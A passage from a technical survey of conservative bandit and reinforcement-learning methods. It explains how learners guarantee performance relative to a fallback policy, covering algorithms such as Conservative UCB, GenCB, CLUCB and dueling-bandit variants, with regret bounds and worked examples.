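If UCB's regret over the run is at most R, saving enough reward to cover it takes about R/(εb) rounds. If the fallback is worse than the best action by Δ₀ per round, these rounds add about RΔ₀/(εb) to the regret. In the worst case, saving first therefore multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(εb), which is 20 in the example.

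With four alternatives, T = 10,000 and a failure probability of 1/T, the formula for R gives about 676 before constants. BudgetFirst would need 13,500 rounds to save enough budget, so it plays the fallback for the entire run. Over a million rounds, it saves for about 162,000 rounds and earns 16,200 less reward during them than the best action would.

### Conservative UCB, line by line

Conservative UCB alternates between saving and exploring. Its inputs are b, ε and a permitted probability of failure, and each round t has four steps.

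1. *Compute confidence intervals.* For an alternative that the learner has played N times, the interval is its average reward plus or minus √(ψ/N), and the lower end is never below zero. The number ψ grows slowly with N, and Wu and colleagues choose it so that all intervals hold in all rounds with the required probability. Both ends of the fallback's interval equal b.
2. *Choose a candidate.* This is the action with the highest upper end, as in ordinary UCB.
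3. *Estimate the budget pessimistically.* The learner values every past play, and the candidate's next play, at the lower end of that action's current interval. It adds up these values and subtracts (1 − ε)bt.
4. *Play or save.* If the estimate is at least zero, the learner plays the candidate. Otherwise, it plays the fallback.

As long as the intervals contain the true values, the true budget is at least as large as the estimate, so the learner keeps its promise. The estimate in step 3 also improves over time because it revalues past plays using new data. If the learner tried an action 50 times when it knew little about it, better data later raises the reward credited to all 50 plays.

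The pessimism slows exploration at first. Wu and colleagues give two formulas for ψ, and the tighter one is about 17 in the example. Suppose every average reward equals its mean. The lower end of the confidence interval for the best alternative then stays at zero until the learner has played it 48 times, by which point it has tried each of the others about 27 times. Since the learner credits none of these 129 trials with any reward yet, it has to play the fallback in nine rounds out of ten, and reaches this point only after about 1,290 rounds. Its true budget is then about 61, but its estimate is close to zero.

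The intervals allow for noise with a standard deviation of 1. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, intervals half as wide are valid. The learner then needs about a quarter as many plays to reach the same precision, which cuts the number of fallback rounds to about a quarter.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that when the budget is too low for the candidate, the learner can play the action with the highest lower end, which may by then be an alternative that has proved better than the fallback. They argue that this reduces the regret by at most a constant factor. In the example it makes no difference, because the learner stops needing the fallback before any lower end exceeds 0.5.

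### Why the extra regret is additive

Let Δᵢ be the gap between alternative i and the best action, K the number of alternatives and L the value of ψ for T plays. Wu and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, Conservative UCB keeps its promise in every round and has regret of at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(εb) + (6L/(εb)) · Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

The first sum is over the suboptimal alternatives, and the last is over all K. The regret here is pseudo-regret. In the worst case, the bound is of order √(KTL) + KL/(εb). UCB alone has the first term, so the promise adds the second term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

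The proof bounds the number of fallback rounds. In the last one, the pessimistic estimate for the candidate was negative, so the εb saved in each fallback round hadn't covered what the alternatives had used up. How much an alternative can use up depends on its mean.

- If its mean is below (1 − ε)b, every play lowers the true budget. But UCB plays an action with gap Δᵢ at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times, so it can use up at most about 6L/Δᵢ.
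- If its mean is above (1 − ε)b by x, its true contribution grows as xN, while the deduction for uncertainty grows only as √(LN). The deduction can exceed the contribution by at most L/(4x), however long the run lasts.

In the example, the best alternative is 0.15 above the required 0.45 and L is about 18, so that alternative can use up at most 30 units of the reward budget. The learner then has enough credit from past plays to keep exploring without the fallback.

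The extra regret also depends on how good the fallback is. If it is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse, UCB discards them quickly and the fallback rounds add little regret, even for a small ε.

The constants make the bound weak at ordinary horizons. In the example, the bound is about 6,500, while always playing the fallback gives a regret of 1,000. The bound drops below the fallback's regret after about 75,000 rounds.

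A calculation that ignores chance variation better estimates the likely regret. The learner plays the fallback about 3,450 times, all within the first 4,500 rounds, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 500. UCB without the promise would have a regret of about 175. If the run lasts 100,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rises only to about 650, so its average regret per round falls from 0.05 to 0.0065.

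Wu and colleagues ran simulations with these means, averaging about 4,000 runs for each setting. In one set they fixed T at 10,000 and varied ε from 0 to 1, and in the other they fixed ε at 0.1 and varied T up to 100,000. Conservative UCB did worse than UCB when ε was small but was nearly as good when T was large. BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore.

### How much of the price is unavoidable

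The lower bound that Wu and colleagues prove for conservative bandits has explicit constants. For some set of mean rewards, any algorithm that keeps the promise has regret of at least

max{ K/(51.5 εb), √(KT)/7.2 },

provided that b isn't too close to 0 or 1.

The proof uses alternatives that differ from the fallback by Δ = K/(4εbT). To tell a slightly worse alternative from a slightly better one, the learner has to play it more than 1/(4Δ²) times. If all K alternatives are worse, testing them loses more than K/(4Δ) = εbT in reward, which is more than the total loss allowed under the promise.

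In the example with 10,000 rounds, the term for the promise is 1.6 and the term for the ordinary difficulty of the bandit problem is 28. The promise term is larger only when ε is below about 0.6%, and at ε = 0.1% it is 155. Conservative UCB matches the order of the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants differ greatly.

### When the fallback's reward is unknown

If the learner doesn't know b, Conservative UCB needs two changes. The fallback gets a confidence interval like any other action, and the budget estimate becomes

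Σᵢ Nᵢ·lowᵢ + low(candidate) + (N₀ − (1 − ε)t)·high₀.

Here N₀ and Nᵢ are the numbers of times the fallback and alternative i have been played, lowᵢ is the lower end of alternative i's interval, and high₀ is the upper end of the fallback's interval.

An optimistic value for the fallback makes the pessimistic estimate more cautious when the learner has played the fallback in fewer than 90% of rounds, because a better fallback then raises the required reward by more than it raises the reward earned. If the learner has played the fallback in at least 90% of rounds, it has met the requirement whatever the fallback's average reward, so the first trial still comes in round 10. The regret bound barely changes, with a 7 in place of the 6, and the two versions performed similarly in the simulations.

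The formula uses one value of b for both the reward earned and the reward required. An estimate that used the low end of b's range for the reward earned and the high end for the reward required would count the same uncertainty twice. If the fallback's reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and ε is 0.1, these separate bounds give a budget change of 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14 for playing the fallback, although playing it adds at least 0.04. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* measures the effect of this double counting for actions described by features, where data on one action also help to predict others.

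The paper compares three ways of keeping the budget in simulations of 200 rounds with ε = 0.05. Before each run, the learner received 20 past observations, either of varied actions or of the fallback alone.

| Budget estimate | Fallback rounds, varied history | Fallback rounds, fallback-only history |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, never revised | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Bound on the difference, never revised | 19.4% | 91.8% |
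| Bound on the difference, revised with new data | 0.5% | 12.1% |

All three methods met the guarantee in every run. With varied data, most of the improvement came from bounding the difference directly. When the data covered only the fallback, the learner also had to revise its early estimates, as Conservative UCB does. Otherwise, the pessimistic deductions for its first trials stayed in the budget for the rest of the run.

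### The higher price against an adversary

Confidence intervals are no use against an adversary, because an action's past rewards don't limit its future ones. Wu and colleagues therefore define the budget for this case by the rewards the learner has actually received and assume that the fallback always pays exactly b. They take any standard adversarial algorithm whose regret bound holds at all times with high probability. Before each round t, the learner checks whether

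reward received so far ≥ (1 − ε)bt.

If so, even a reward of zero would not break the promise, and it follows the standard algorithm. Otherwise, it plays the fallback. The promise now holds with certainty, and only the regret bound can fail.

The extra regret is of order K/(εb)², up to logarithms, instead of K/(εb). In the example, 1/(εb)² is 400, while 1/(εb) is 20. After t rounds of exploring, the standard algorithm may fall behind the fallback by order √(Kt), while the allowance grows as εbt. The allowance covers this shortfall only after about K/(εb)² rounds, and the proof counts each of these rounds as a possible loss of 1.

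With random rewards, a fallback that is far from optimal is less of a problem, because the better action also gives higher rewards when the learner explores, which refills the budget. An adversary can make an alternative give high rewards mainly in rounds when the learner is likely to be playing the fallback to build up its budget. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the extra regret in the adversarial setting is unavoidable or comes from their algorithm or analysis.

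The full bound is so large that, with four alternatives, εb = 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, it doesn't drop below T until about 230 million rounds.

### Counting the rewards actually received

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* applies the same test to random rewards. Its method, GenCB, works with any standard bandit algorithm. The learner follows that algorithm when the rewards received so far are enough to meet the constraint even if the next reward is zero, and otherwise plays the fallback.

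GenCB can behave differently from Conservative UCB after the first trial. Suppose that each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, except the fallback, which always gives 0.5. Both learners make their first trial in round 10. If the reward is 1, GenCB's budget rises from 0.45 to 1 and it can try another action immediately, whereas Conservative UCB doesn't count the reward and has to play the fallback for nine more rounds. If the reward is 0, both have to play the fallback for nine more rounds.

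GenCB's guarantee covers the money in the account, so it suits a start-up that must repay a debt. But it requires a fallback with a predictable reward, such as the bank deposit in the paper's example, where shares are the alternatives. The method also works if the fallback's reward varies within a known range above zero.

Neither guarantee implies the other. After a few lucky rewards, a GenCB learner can choose actions with low means and so violate the guarantee on mean rewards. Conservative UCB can satisfy that guarantee and still, through bad luck, collect less than 90% of the fallback's actual reward.

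The GenCB paper bounds the extra regret by a constant multiple of Δ₀ that doesn't grow with T, whereas Conservative UCB's extra term grows with the logarithm of T when the failure probability is 1/T. But the general proof has a gap. It applies a bound on chance variation to the last round in which the learner plays the fallback, as if that round were fixed in advance, but which round is last depends on the rewards. A complete proof needs bounds that hold in all rounds at once.

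In the paper's experiments, the fallback earned 0.7 per round and the means of 24, 72 or 144 alternatives were evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2. Over 50 runs per setting, GenCB had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB, and its extra regret over ordinary UCB stayed constant as T grew. The alternatives' means help to explain the size of GenCB's advantage over Conservative UCB. With ε = 0.1, a randomly chosen alternative earns 0.13 less than the required 0.63 on average. The surplus from two fallback rounds makes up that shortfall, but a learner that assumes an early trial will earn nothing needs nine such rounds.

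The paper also extends the budget to an objective that rewards a high mean and penalises variance. Switching between actions with different means adds variance, so even a fallback round can lower the score. The guarantee therefore requires ερb > 2, where ρ is the weight on the mean. With b = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, ρ must exceed 28.6. One of the three weights in the experiments is 10, which is too low for every ε tested.

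### Making any standard algorithm conservative

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that BudgetFirst builds up a far larger reward budget than it needs. The budget is large enough to cover the standard algorithm's regret over all T rounds, but a good algorithm starts to replenish it long before round T.

Suppose that the standard algorithm has regret of at most c√t after any t rounds of exploring. The best action earns Δ₀ + εb more per round than the promise requires, so the amount by which the learner falls short of the promise while exploring is at most

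c√t − (Δ₀ + εb)t.

This expression rises and then falls, and its maximum, c²/(4(Δ₀ + εb)), doesn't depend on T. Playing the fallback adds εb to the budget each round, so it can build up that amount in c²/(4εb(Δ₀ + εb)) rounds.

In the example, the regret of 676 over 10,000 rounds given earlier corresponds to c ≈ 6.8. The shortfall peaks at about 76 after roughly 500 rounds of exploring. Yang and colleagues call the resulting method Budget-Exploration. It has the same two stages as BudgetFirst and differs only in how long it builds up its budget.

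| Rounds T | Saving time, BudgetFirst | Saving time, Budget-Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 162,000 | 2,200 |

These figures leave out constants, and the small increase in the right-hand column comes from a logarithm in c. The total regret is of order

c√T + c²Δ₀/(εb(εb + Δ₀)),

up to logarithms. For separate actions c is of order √K, and for rewards that are linear in d features it is of order d.

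Budget-Exploration requires the value of Δ₀, which operators rarely know. A second method, LCBCE (Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration), avoids this requirement by working like Conservative UCB. The standard algorithm proposes a policy and supplies lower bounds on the rewards of every policy it has tried, and the learner follows the proposal only if the pessimistic budget allows it. The regret is of the same order if the lower bounds are close enough to the true values. With UCB as the standard algorithm, LCBCE is nearly the same as Conservative UCB, so its better regret bound comes mostly from the analysis.

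A programmer should implement the condition in the paper's text, not the one in its pseudocode. In the pseudocode, the learner plays the fallback whenever its credit from exploring is below its savings. Each fallback round increases the savings and so raises the credit needed to explore, which means a learner that starts with lower bounds of zero never explores.

The same expression also gives a lower bound. If every algorithm must lose at least order √(Kt) on some problem when it explores for t rounds, then every conservative algorithm must save enough to cover the peak of the shortfall. Each fallback round it uses for this costs Δ₀, so the regret must be at least of order

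KΔ₀/(εb(εb + Δ₀)).

This refines Wu and colleagues' bound by accounting for the quality of the fallback. In the example, the new term is 53, ignoring constants, when the fallback is 0.1 below the best action, and 13 when it is 0.01 below. Wu and colleagues' term, K/(εb), would be 80 in both cases. The two terms agree on the problems used in Wu and colleagues' proof, where Δ₀ is much larger than εb. Yang and colleagues obtain lower bounds for other settings by replacing √K with the constant from each setting's standard lower bound.

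### Why a deterministic fallback is enough

Lattimore showed that if a learner keeps its regret relative to one action below a constant, its regret relative to some other action must grow in proportion to T. The fallback here is also a single action, but it earns εb more than the promise requires in every round, and the learner can use this surplus to try other actions.

If the learner had to match the fallback's full reward, ε would be zero and playing the fallback would add nothing to the budget. With a fixed allowance of 1 and b = 0.5, the learner could then try a zero-reward action only twice, however long the run. With ε = 0.1, it can try such an action 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds and 100,000 times in a million. The amount of data on the alternatives therefore grows with T, even though fallback rounds provide none of it.

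*SHPRR* (2026) studies a learner that must identify the best action while keeping its loss relative to the fallback's mean reward within a fixed allowance. The learner can't play the fallback. Rewards above that mean add to what remains of the allowance and rewards below it reduce it, so after a run of bad results the learner has no safe action it can use to rebuild the allowance.

The original problem returns when ε is very small. With ε = 1/T, the fallback's surplus over the whole run is only b, enough for about one blind trial. More generally, Wu and colleagues point out that if ε shrinks as T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the promise can add regret of order T^a.

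The surplus is also a real loss if the fallback is the best action. Suppose all four alternatives in the example had mean 0.4. Without chance variation, Conservative UCB would play them about 1,600 times in 10,000 rounds and earn about 160 less than the fallback. This loss is well within the permitted 500, but far more than the loss of 1 that Müller and colleagues guarantee when the fallback covers every action.

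## Extending the budget rule to contexts, general models and preferences

Conservative UCB keeps a separate average for each action. That stops working when the right action depends on a *context*, such as who is visiting a website, because the same visitor and page may never occur together twice. The learner then needs a model that predicts rewards from features of the visitor and the page. It also uses this model to estimate its reward budget, so errors in the model can also make the budget wrong.

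### CLUCB: one parameter for all past plays

The simplest model is linear. Each action a in round t has a list of d features φ, and its mean reward is θ·φ for some unknown list of weights θ. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extends the budget rule to this model with a method called CLUCB. The fallback can choose a different action for each context, and the learner knows the mean reward bₜ of that choice. Each round of CLUCB has four steps.

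1. The learner fits θ to its past exploratory plays by regularised least squares. Around the estimate it draws an ellipsoid, the *confidence set*, that contains the true θ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. (In this section δ is a failure probability, except where the text mentions coverage.)
2. Its candidate is the action with the highest reward under any θ in the set.
3. It finds the θ in the set that gives the lowest total reward for all exploratory plays so far plus the candidate.
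4. If that total, plus the known rewards from fallback rounds, is at least (1 − ε) of the fallback's total, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the fallback.

Step 3 uses a single θ for the whole history. A θ that makes one past play look bad may make another look good, so the result is less pessimistic than adding up a separate worst case for each play.

The regret splits into two parts. On exploratory rounds CLUCB does what the standard linear method would do, which gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithms. Every other round costs at most Δₕ, the fallback's largest gap to the best action in any context. As with Budget-Exploration, the shortfall has a peak that doesn't depend on T, because the errors in the estimated budget grow only as d√m over m exploratory plays. The number of fallback rounds is of order

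d² / ( εr(εr + Δ) ),

again up to logarithms, where r is the fallback's lowest mean reward and Δ its smallest gap to the best action in any context. (The paper's theorem on this count leaves out the factor 1/(εr), which its proof requires.) A fallback that picks the best action for even one kind of visitor has Δ = 0, and the count then grows as 1/ε².

The constants in the bound are very large. With four features, r = 0.5, ε = 0.1, Δ = 0.1, a failure probability of 0.001 and all scale constants set to 1, the bound allows about 130 million fallback rounds. CLUCB did much better in simulations with 100 actions, four features, a fallback that always played the tenth-best action, and 40,000 rounds. It stayed on the fallback at first, then its regret per round approached that of the standard method. It never broke the promise in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas the standard method broke it in many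 of them, especially for small ε.

If the learner doesn't know the fallback's reward, it can use the same model to estimate it. The paper's modified test requires

lowest total for exploratory plays + ε · (lowest total for fallback rounds) ≥ (1 − ε) · (highest total the fallback could have earned on the exploratory rounds).

The extra regret loses the help from Δ and becomes of order d²Δₕ/(εr)², three times as large in the example.

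When rewards aren't linear in the features, no θ is correct and the proof no longer applies. If one of the features is a constant, least squares still makes the predicted rewards on past rounds add up almost exactly to the rewards received, but this doesn't limit the error in the prediction for the next action.

### CLUCB2: counting the rewards received

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of a conservative method's extra regret comes from the guarantee itself. In a simulation, Conservative UCB had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB when it was given the exact budget. Its regret was much higher with the usual pessimistic estimate of the budget, so most of the extra regret came from the estimate.

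Their method, CLUCB2, replaces the estimate for past plays with the rewards received, minus an allowance for noise. (The CLUCB paper uses the same name for a different algorithm, its version with an unknown fallback reward.) After m exploratory plays, the allowance is of order √m regardless of the number of features, d, while CLUCB's deduction can reach order √(dm). With m = 1,000, a failure probability of 0.001 and scale constants of 1, CLUCB2 deducts about 223. CLUCB can deduct up to 267 with four features and 619 with 25, but at most about 149 with one, so CLUCB2's estimate isn't always tighter.

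CLUCB2 also tests every action instead of just the most optimistic one. It plays the passing action with the highest upper estimate, if that estimate exceeds the fallback's reward. Wu and colleagues' alternative is to play the action with the highest *lower* estimate, which builds up the budget faster but favours actions the learner already understands. CLUCB2's regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's, but Garcelon and colleagues report lower regret in experiments on synthetic and real data.

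The change also makes the promise much less dependent on the model. The allowance for noise is valid whether or not rewards are linear, so the model affects the test only through the predicted reward of the next action. If the learner caps that prediction at 1, a wrong model can overstate the budget by at most 1 at any time, because the next test uses the reward actually received. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, which also applies its budget of received rewards to linear bandits, removes even this dependence by counting the next action's reward as zero. A wrong model can still cause high regret under either method, since the learner may keep choosing the wrong actions.

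Garcelon and colleagues also study a promise that must hold only at set checkpoints, since a manager may check performance every few days rather than after every customer. Between checkpoints the learner can fall below the promised total, as long as it makes up the shortfall by the next one. Suppose the fallback earns 0.5 per round, ε is 0.1 and the first checkpoint comes after 1,000 rounds. The learner can then start with 100 trials of unknown actions, even if they all earn no reward, because 900 fallback rounds make up the 45-unit shortfall. Under the original promise it could make only one such trial in every ten rounds. As the checkpoints become rarer, the regret bound approaches the bound without a promise.

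All these methods assume the learner sees the context before it acts. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) studies a learner that knows only the context's distribution.

### Per-round promises across many tasks

When the guarantee must hold in every round, the learner has no budget to draw on, so it must be confident that each action meets the guarantee. Lin and Moothedath reduce the data needed for this by learning many related tasks at once. They assume that the weights θ of all M tasks are combinations of the same r vectors, with r much smaller than d.

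In the first stage, the learner makes small random changes to the fallback's action, as described earlier. It uses the results to estimate the patterns the tasks share, then each task's own combination of them. In later stages, it plays the action that looks best under the latest estimate and refits after each stage.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, separate per-round learners have total regret of order dM√T, and the shared learner has regret of order √(rMT). With M = 100 tasks, d = 100 features, r = 5 patterns and T = 10,000 rounds, the first figure is a million. That is also the total number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing. The second figure is about 2,200.

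The analysis assumes that the features of the actions played follow a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this fits the random first stage but is restrictive once the learner chooses actions for their estimated reward. The learner may also pick actions below a task's floor if that task doesn't follow the shared patterns.

### Inverse gap weighting

Linear models are too simple for many problems, and confidence sets are hard to build for models such as neural networks. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) avoids confidence sets. It uses costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and the learner must keep its total mean cost at or below (1 + ε) times the fallback's. This limit differs from the reward-based one. If the fallback costs 0.1 per round and ε is 0.1, the permitted loss is 0.01 per round, whereas 10% of the equivalent reward of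 0.9 would be 0.09.

Their first method, C-SquareCB, needs only a regression algorithm that predicts the cost of each action and improves as data arrive. It turns the predictions into probabilities by *inverse gap weighting*. With K actions, each action a other than the one with the lowest predicted cost gets probability

p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ · gap(a) ),

where gap(a) is its predicted cost minus the lowest one. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the rest. If three actions have predicted costs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 and γ is 100, the probabilities are about 90.4%, 7.7% and 1.9%.

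The rule explores actions less often in proportion to their predicted extra loss. Since p(a) · gap(a) is below 1/γ, each alternative adds less than 1/γ to the predicted loss per round. C-SquareCB raises γ with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, so it explores less as its predictions improve.

### Certifying the budget from prediction error

The learner draws a candidate from these probabilities and then checks the budget. After m exploratory rounds, it adds up

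- the predicted cost of those rounds, averaged over the learner's draw;
- the predicted cost of the candidate;
- the known cost of the fallback rounds;
- a correction of 16√( m(Reg + ln(4/δ)) ).

If the sum is at most (1 + ε) times the fallback's total cost, it plays the candidate.

Reg is the regret of the regression algorithm, meaning its total squared error minus that of the best function in its class. If the true cost function belongs to the class, a small Reg implies a small sum of squared differences between predicted and true mean costs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the differences add up to at most √m times the square root of that sum. The budget depends only on the total of the differences, although any single prediction may be badly off.

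The correction is large. With Reg = 10 and δ = 0.01, it is about 64√m, which exceeds the largest possible cost of the m exploratory rounds until m is more than 4,000. Suppose the fallback has a cost of 0.5, the best action has a cost of 0.4 and ε is 0.1. Even if every prediction were exact and the learner always explored the best action, it would need about 137,000 fallback rounds to cover the correction at its peak.

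Ignoring constants and logarithms in 1/δ, the regret of C-SquareCB is of order

√(KT·Reg) + K·Reg / ( εy(εy + Δ) ),

where y is the fallback's lowest cost and Δ is again its smallest gap. For the neural networks in the paper, Reg is of order ln T, so the price of the promise grows slowly with the horizon, while in the linear case it is constant.

The second method, C-FastCB, measures prediction error with a logarithmic loss. Its main regret term is of order √(K·L\*·Reg), up to a logarithmic factor, where L\* is the total cost of the best policy. If that policy costs 0.01 per round, then after T = 10,000 rounds L\* is 100, so √L\* is 10, while √T is 100. The extra regret from the safety guarantee has nearly the same form as before.

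In experiments on six classification datasets, each action was a guess at the class, with a loss of 0.01 if right and 1 if wrong. Over 5,000 rounds, both methods had lower regret than the linear method. They also stayed within the budget in tests that compared them with versions lacking the budget check. But the fallback always guessed the same class, so the tests give little evidence about protecting a good fallback. The theory is also uninformative at 5,000 rounds. The fallback is sometimes right, so y = 0.01 and Δ = 0, and with ε = 0.1 the factor 1/(εy)² is a million.

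The argument fails if the true cost function lies outside the class. The best function in the class then has its own error, which Reg doesn't include, and the total error can grow in proportion to m while the correction grows only as √m. For example, if the model keeps predicting 0.5 for actions that cost 0.6, a learner with a limit of 0.55 per round will eventually exceed its budget. Deb and colleagues point out that adding up observed costs would be an easier way to stay within the budget, but they reject it because their proof could not then limit the number of fallback rounds. For an operator who doubts the model, adding up observed costs may be the better choice, since too many fallback rounds only increase regret.

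### When users only compare two options

Users can often say which of two options they prefer but can't give reliable ratings. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, the learner shows two items each round and sees only which one the user picks. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden utility and the probability that the user picks item x over item y is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities.

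CLUCB's test leads to the linear regret mentioned earlier when the learner gets its feedback from comparisons. The learner can estimate differences in utility from comparisons but not the overall level, so its lower bound on total utility may stay low however much data it collects. In the paper's example, every possible pair is at least as good as the fallback, yet with ε = 0.1 the original test makes the learner use the fallback in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs. If the learner knows the fallback's utility, it could instead measure each pair relative to the fallback, which would remove the unknown level.

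The paper solves this by changing what the budget counts. An item's *score* is its probability of beating the best item available in that round, so the best item scores ½, the maximum. The learner guarantees that the total score of the better item in each pair is at least (1 − ε) times the fallback's total score.

For linear utilities, the method MaxInP-BC proposes the pair it is least certain about among the items that could still be best. Its confidence set gives an upper limit c on how far the pair's utility can fall below the best item's. A logistic curve's slope is at most ¼, so the better item scores at least ½ − c/4. If s is the fallback's score, the budget changes as follows.

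- Showing the proposed pair adds ½ − c/4 − (1 − ε)s.
- Showing a pair that contains the fallback adds εs.

With s = 0.45 and ε = 0.05, a pair with c = 0.1 adds 0.0475 to the budget. A pair with c = 1 uses up 0.1775, which takes eight fallback rounds to save. The learner accepts every pair with c up to 2ε, because s can't exceed ½. It only needs upper and lower limits on the score s.

The promise counts only the better of the two items shown, so the fallback can appear with any partner. MaxInP-BC picks the most informative partner that could still be best, since comparing the fallback with itself would give no information. Fallback rounds therefore produce useful data, which they often don't in the methods above, but users may see one poor option next to the fallback.

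A second method, BTIGW-BC, handles general utility functions. It draws items by inverse gap weighting and checks its accumulated credits against a bound on its total regret. In both methods, the promise adds a term of order 1/ε² to the regret, and for linear utilities this term doesn't grow with T.

The experiments ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the fallback's, averaged over the problems.

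| Utilities | Required ratio | Lowest ratio without the promise | Lowest ratio with it | Regret with the promise, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 50 items | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 |
| General, 40 items | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1.014 | 2.69 |

The unconstrained methods fell short only for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. Always choosing the fallback was safe, but its regret was 3.5 and 2.47 times that of the conservative methods. The ratios are averages, so single runs may have fallen lower. MaxInP-BC was also tuned to use a confidence set with only 5% of the proven width, so its safety here is an experimental result. In the second test the learner stayed above the fallback throughout, which suggests it was more cautious than the guarantee required.

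A wrong model is harder to notice with preferences than with rewards, because the learner never receives scores to add up and check. The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles in which users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With such a cycle, there may be no best item, and the value of ½ that the whole budget depends on is no longer meaningful. The paper does not resolve this case.

### Certifying a policy from logged data

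An operator can also avoid exploratory losses by testing a new policy before using it. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, do this for search and recommendation systems. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm starts with the production ranker, which is acceptable but could be better. It trains a new policy on the logged results and uses the same kind of data to estimate how well that policy would perform. The new policy replaces the production ranker only once the estimate, allowing for its margin of error, shows that it performs at least as well. Jagerman and colleagues tested the method on text classification and document retrieval.

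The estimate uses importance weighting, which weights each record by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the production system's, so it again depends on coverage. If the new policy always takes an action that the production system takes 10% of the time, and rewards are 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.6 under the new policy and 0.5 under the production system, the advantage of 0.1 exceeds two standard errors after about 2,300 records. If the production system takes the action 1% of the time, about 24,000 records are needed, and if it never takes the action, no amount of data is enough. An operator who repeats the test as data arrive needs a wider margin.

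A wrong reward model does little harm. It may produce a poor candidate, but the importance-weighted test uses logged rewards and known probabilities, so a poor candidate is likely to fail and the old system stays in place. The certificate assumes that users still behave as they did when the data was logged.

### Going back when the model proves wrong

Sometimes a learner can detect that its model is wrong only after the switch. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a context x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always gives a reward of 0.5. The learner wrongly assumes that rewards are linear in x.

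If the learner has tried action 1 in all kinds of contexts, the best straight line for that action is 1.5x − 0.25. This line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the learner makes perfect decisions with a wrong model and earns 0.75 per round. But it now plays action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where the reward is always about 1. The next fit is close to a flat line at 1, and the learner starts playing action 1 in every context, which earns 0.5 per round. These mistakes supply the missing data, the fit improves, and the cycle starts again. In simulations of FALCON+, a method that refits its model at intervals that double in length, average regret first fell and then rose again.

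Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a test for an unexpected drop in total reward. When the learner detects one, it returns to a policy from an earlier stage and limits further updates. If the model is correct, the method keeps the optimal regret rate of FALCON+. If the model has a root-mean-square error of ξ, the extra regret is at most of order ξ√K per round, and the learner doesn't need to know ξ. In the example, with a separate line for each action, ξ is 0.25 and ξ√K is about 0.35. The worst possible policy loses 0.5 per round, so the bound is of little use for an error this large.

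The "safe" policy here is one the learner found itself, not a fallback the operator trusts. Returning to it can earn more reward than using a fallback. In the example, a good earlier policy earns 0.75 per round, while a fallback that always plays action 2 earns 0.5. But the test reacts only after rewards have dropped. Rewards in the example have noise with standard deviation 1, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.5 takes about 80 rounds to exceed two standard errors, and by then the learner has lost about 20 in total reward.

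## Using a fallback in reinforcement learning and control

In a bandit problem, a poor choice lowers only that round's reward, and the fallback works as well in the next round as before. In reinforcement learning and control, actions also change the *state* of the system, such as the stock in a warehouse or the position of a car. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. In each step, the learner sees the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many problems are divided into *episodes* of H steps that begin from the same state, and a policy's *value* is its expected total reward over an episode.

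A learner that returns to its fallback may be in a state from which the fallback can't recover. A single reward is also weak evidence about a policy, because an action that earns a good reward now may lead to poor ones later. The learner therefore has to estimate values over whole episodes.

### When switching back comes too late

For example, a machine may be sound, strained or broken. The fallback runs it at normal speed, which earns 0.5 per step and keeps a sound machine sound. Running a sound machine fast earns 0.9 but leaves it strained. A strained machine earns 0.5 for one more step at either speed and then breaks, and a broken machine earns nothing.

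Suppose the learner applies the bandit version of the reward budget with ε = 0.1, so it must average at least 0.45 reward per step. After nine steps on the fallback, it can earn zero reward in the next step and still meet this requirement. It therefore runs the machine fast in step 10 and then immediately returns to the fallback.

| Step | State | Speed | Total reward | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
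| 9 | Sound | Normal | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | Sound | Fast | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 11 | Strained | Normal | 5.9 | 4.95 |
| 12 | Broken | Normal | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 13 | Broken | Normal | 5.9 | 5.85 |
| 14 | Broken | Normal | 5.9 | 6.3 |

The trial doubles the budget from 0.45 to 0.9, so it looks successful. Four steps later, the learner violates its guarantee even though it has played only the fallback since the trial, and no policy can undo the damage.

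If the fallback could repair a broken machine with probability 1/20 per step, a breakdown would last 20 steps on average. One fast step would then use up 8.5 of the budget on average, which takes 170 fallback steps to accumulate. The learner could meet its guarantee only if it knew about the breakdown before the trial.

### Conservative exploration with a model

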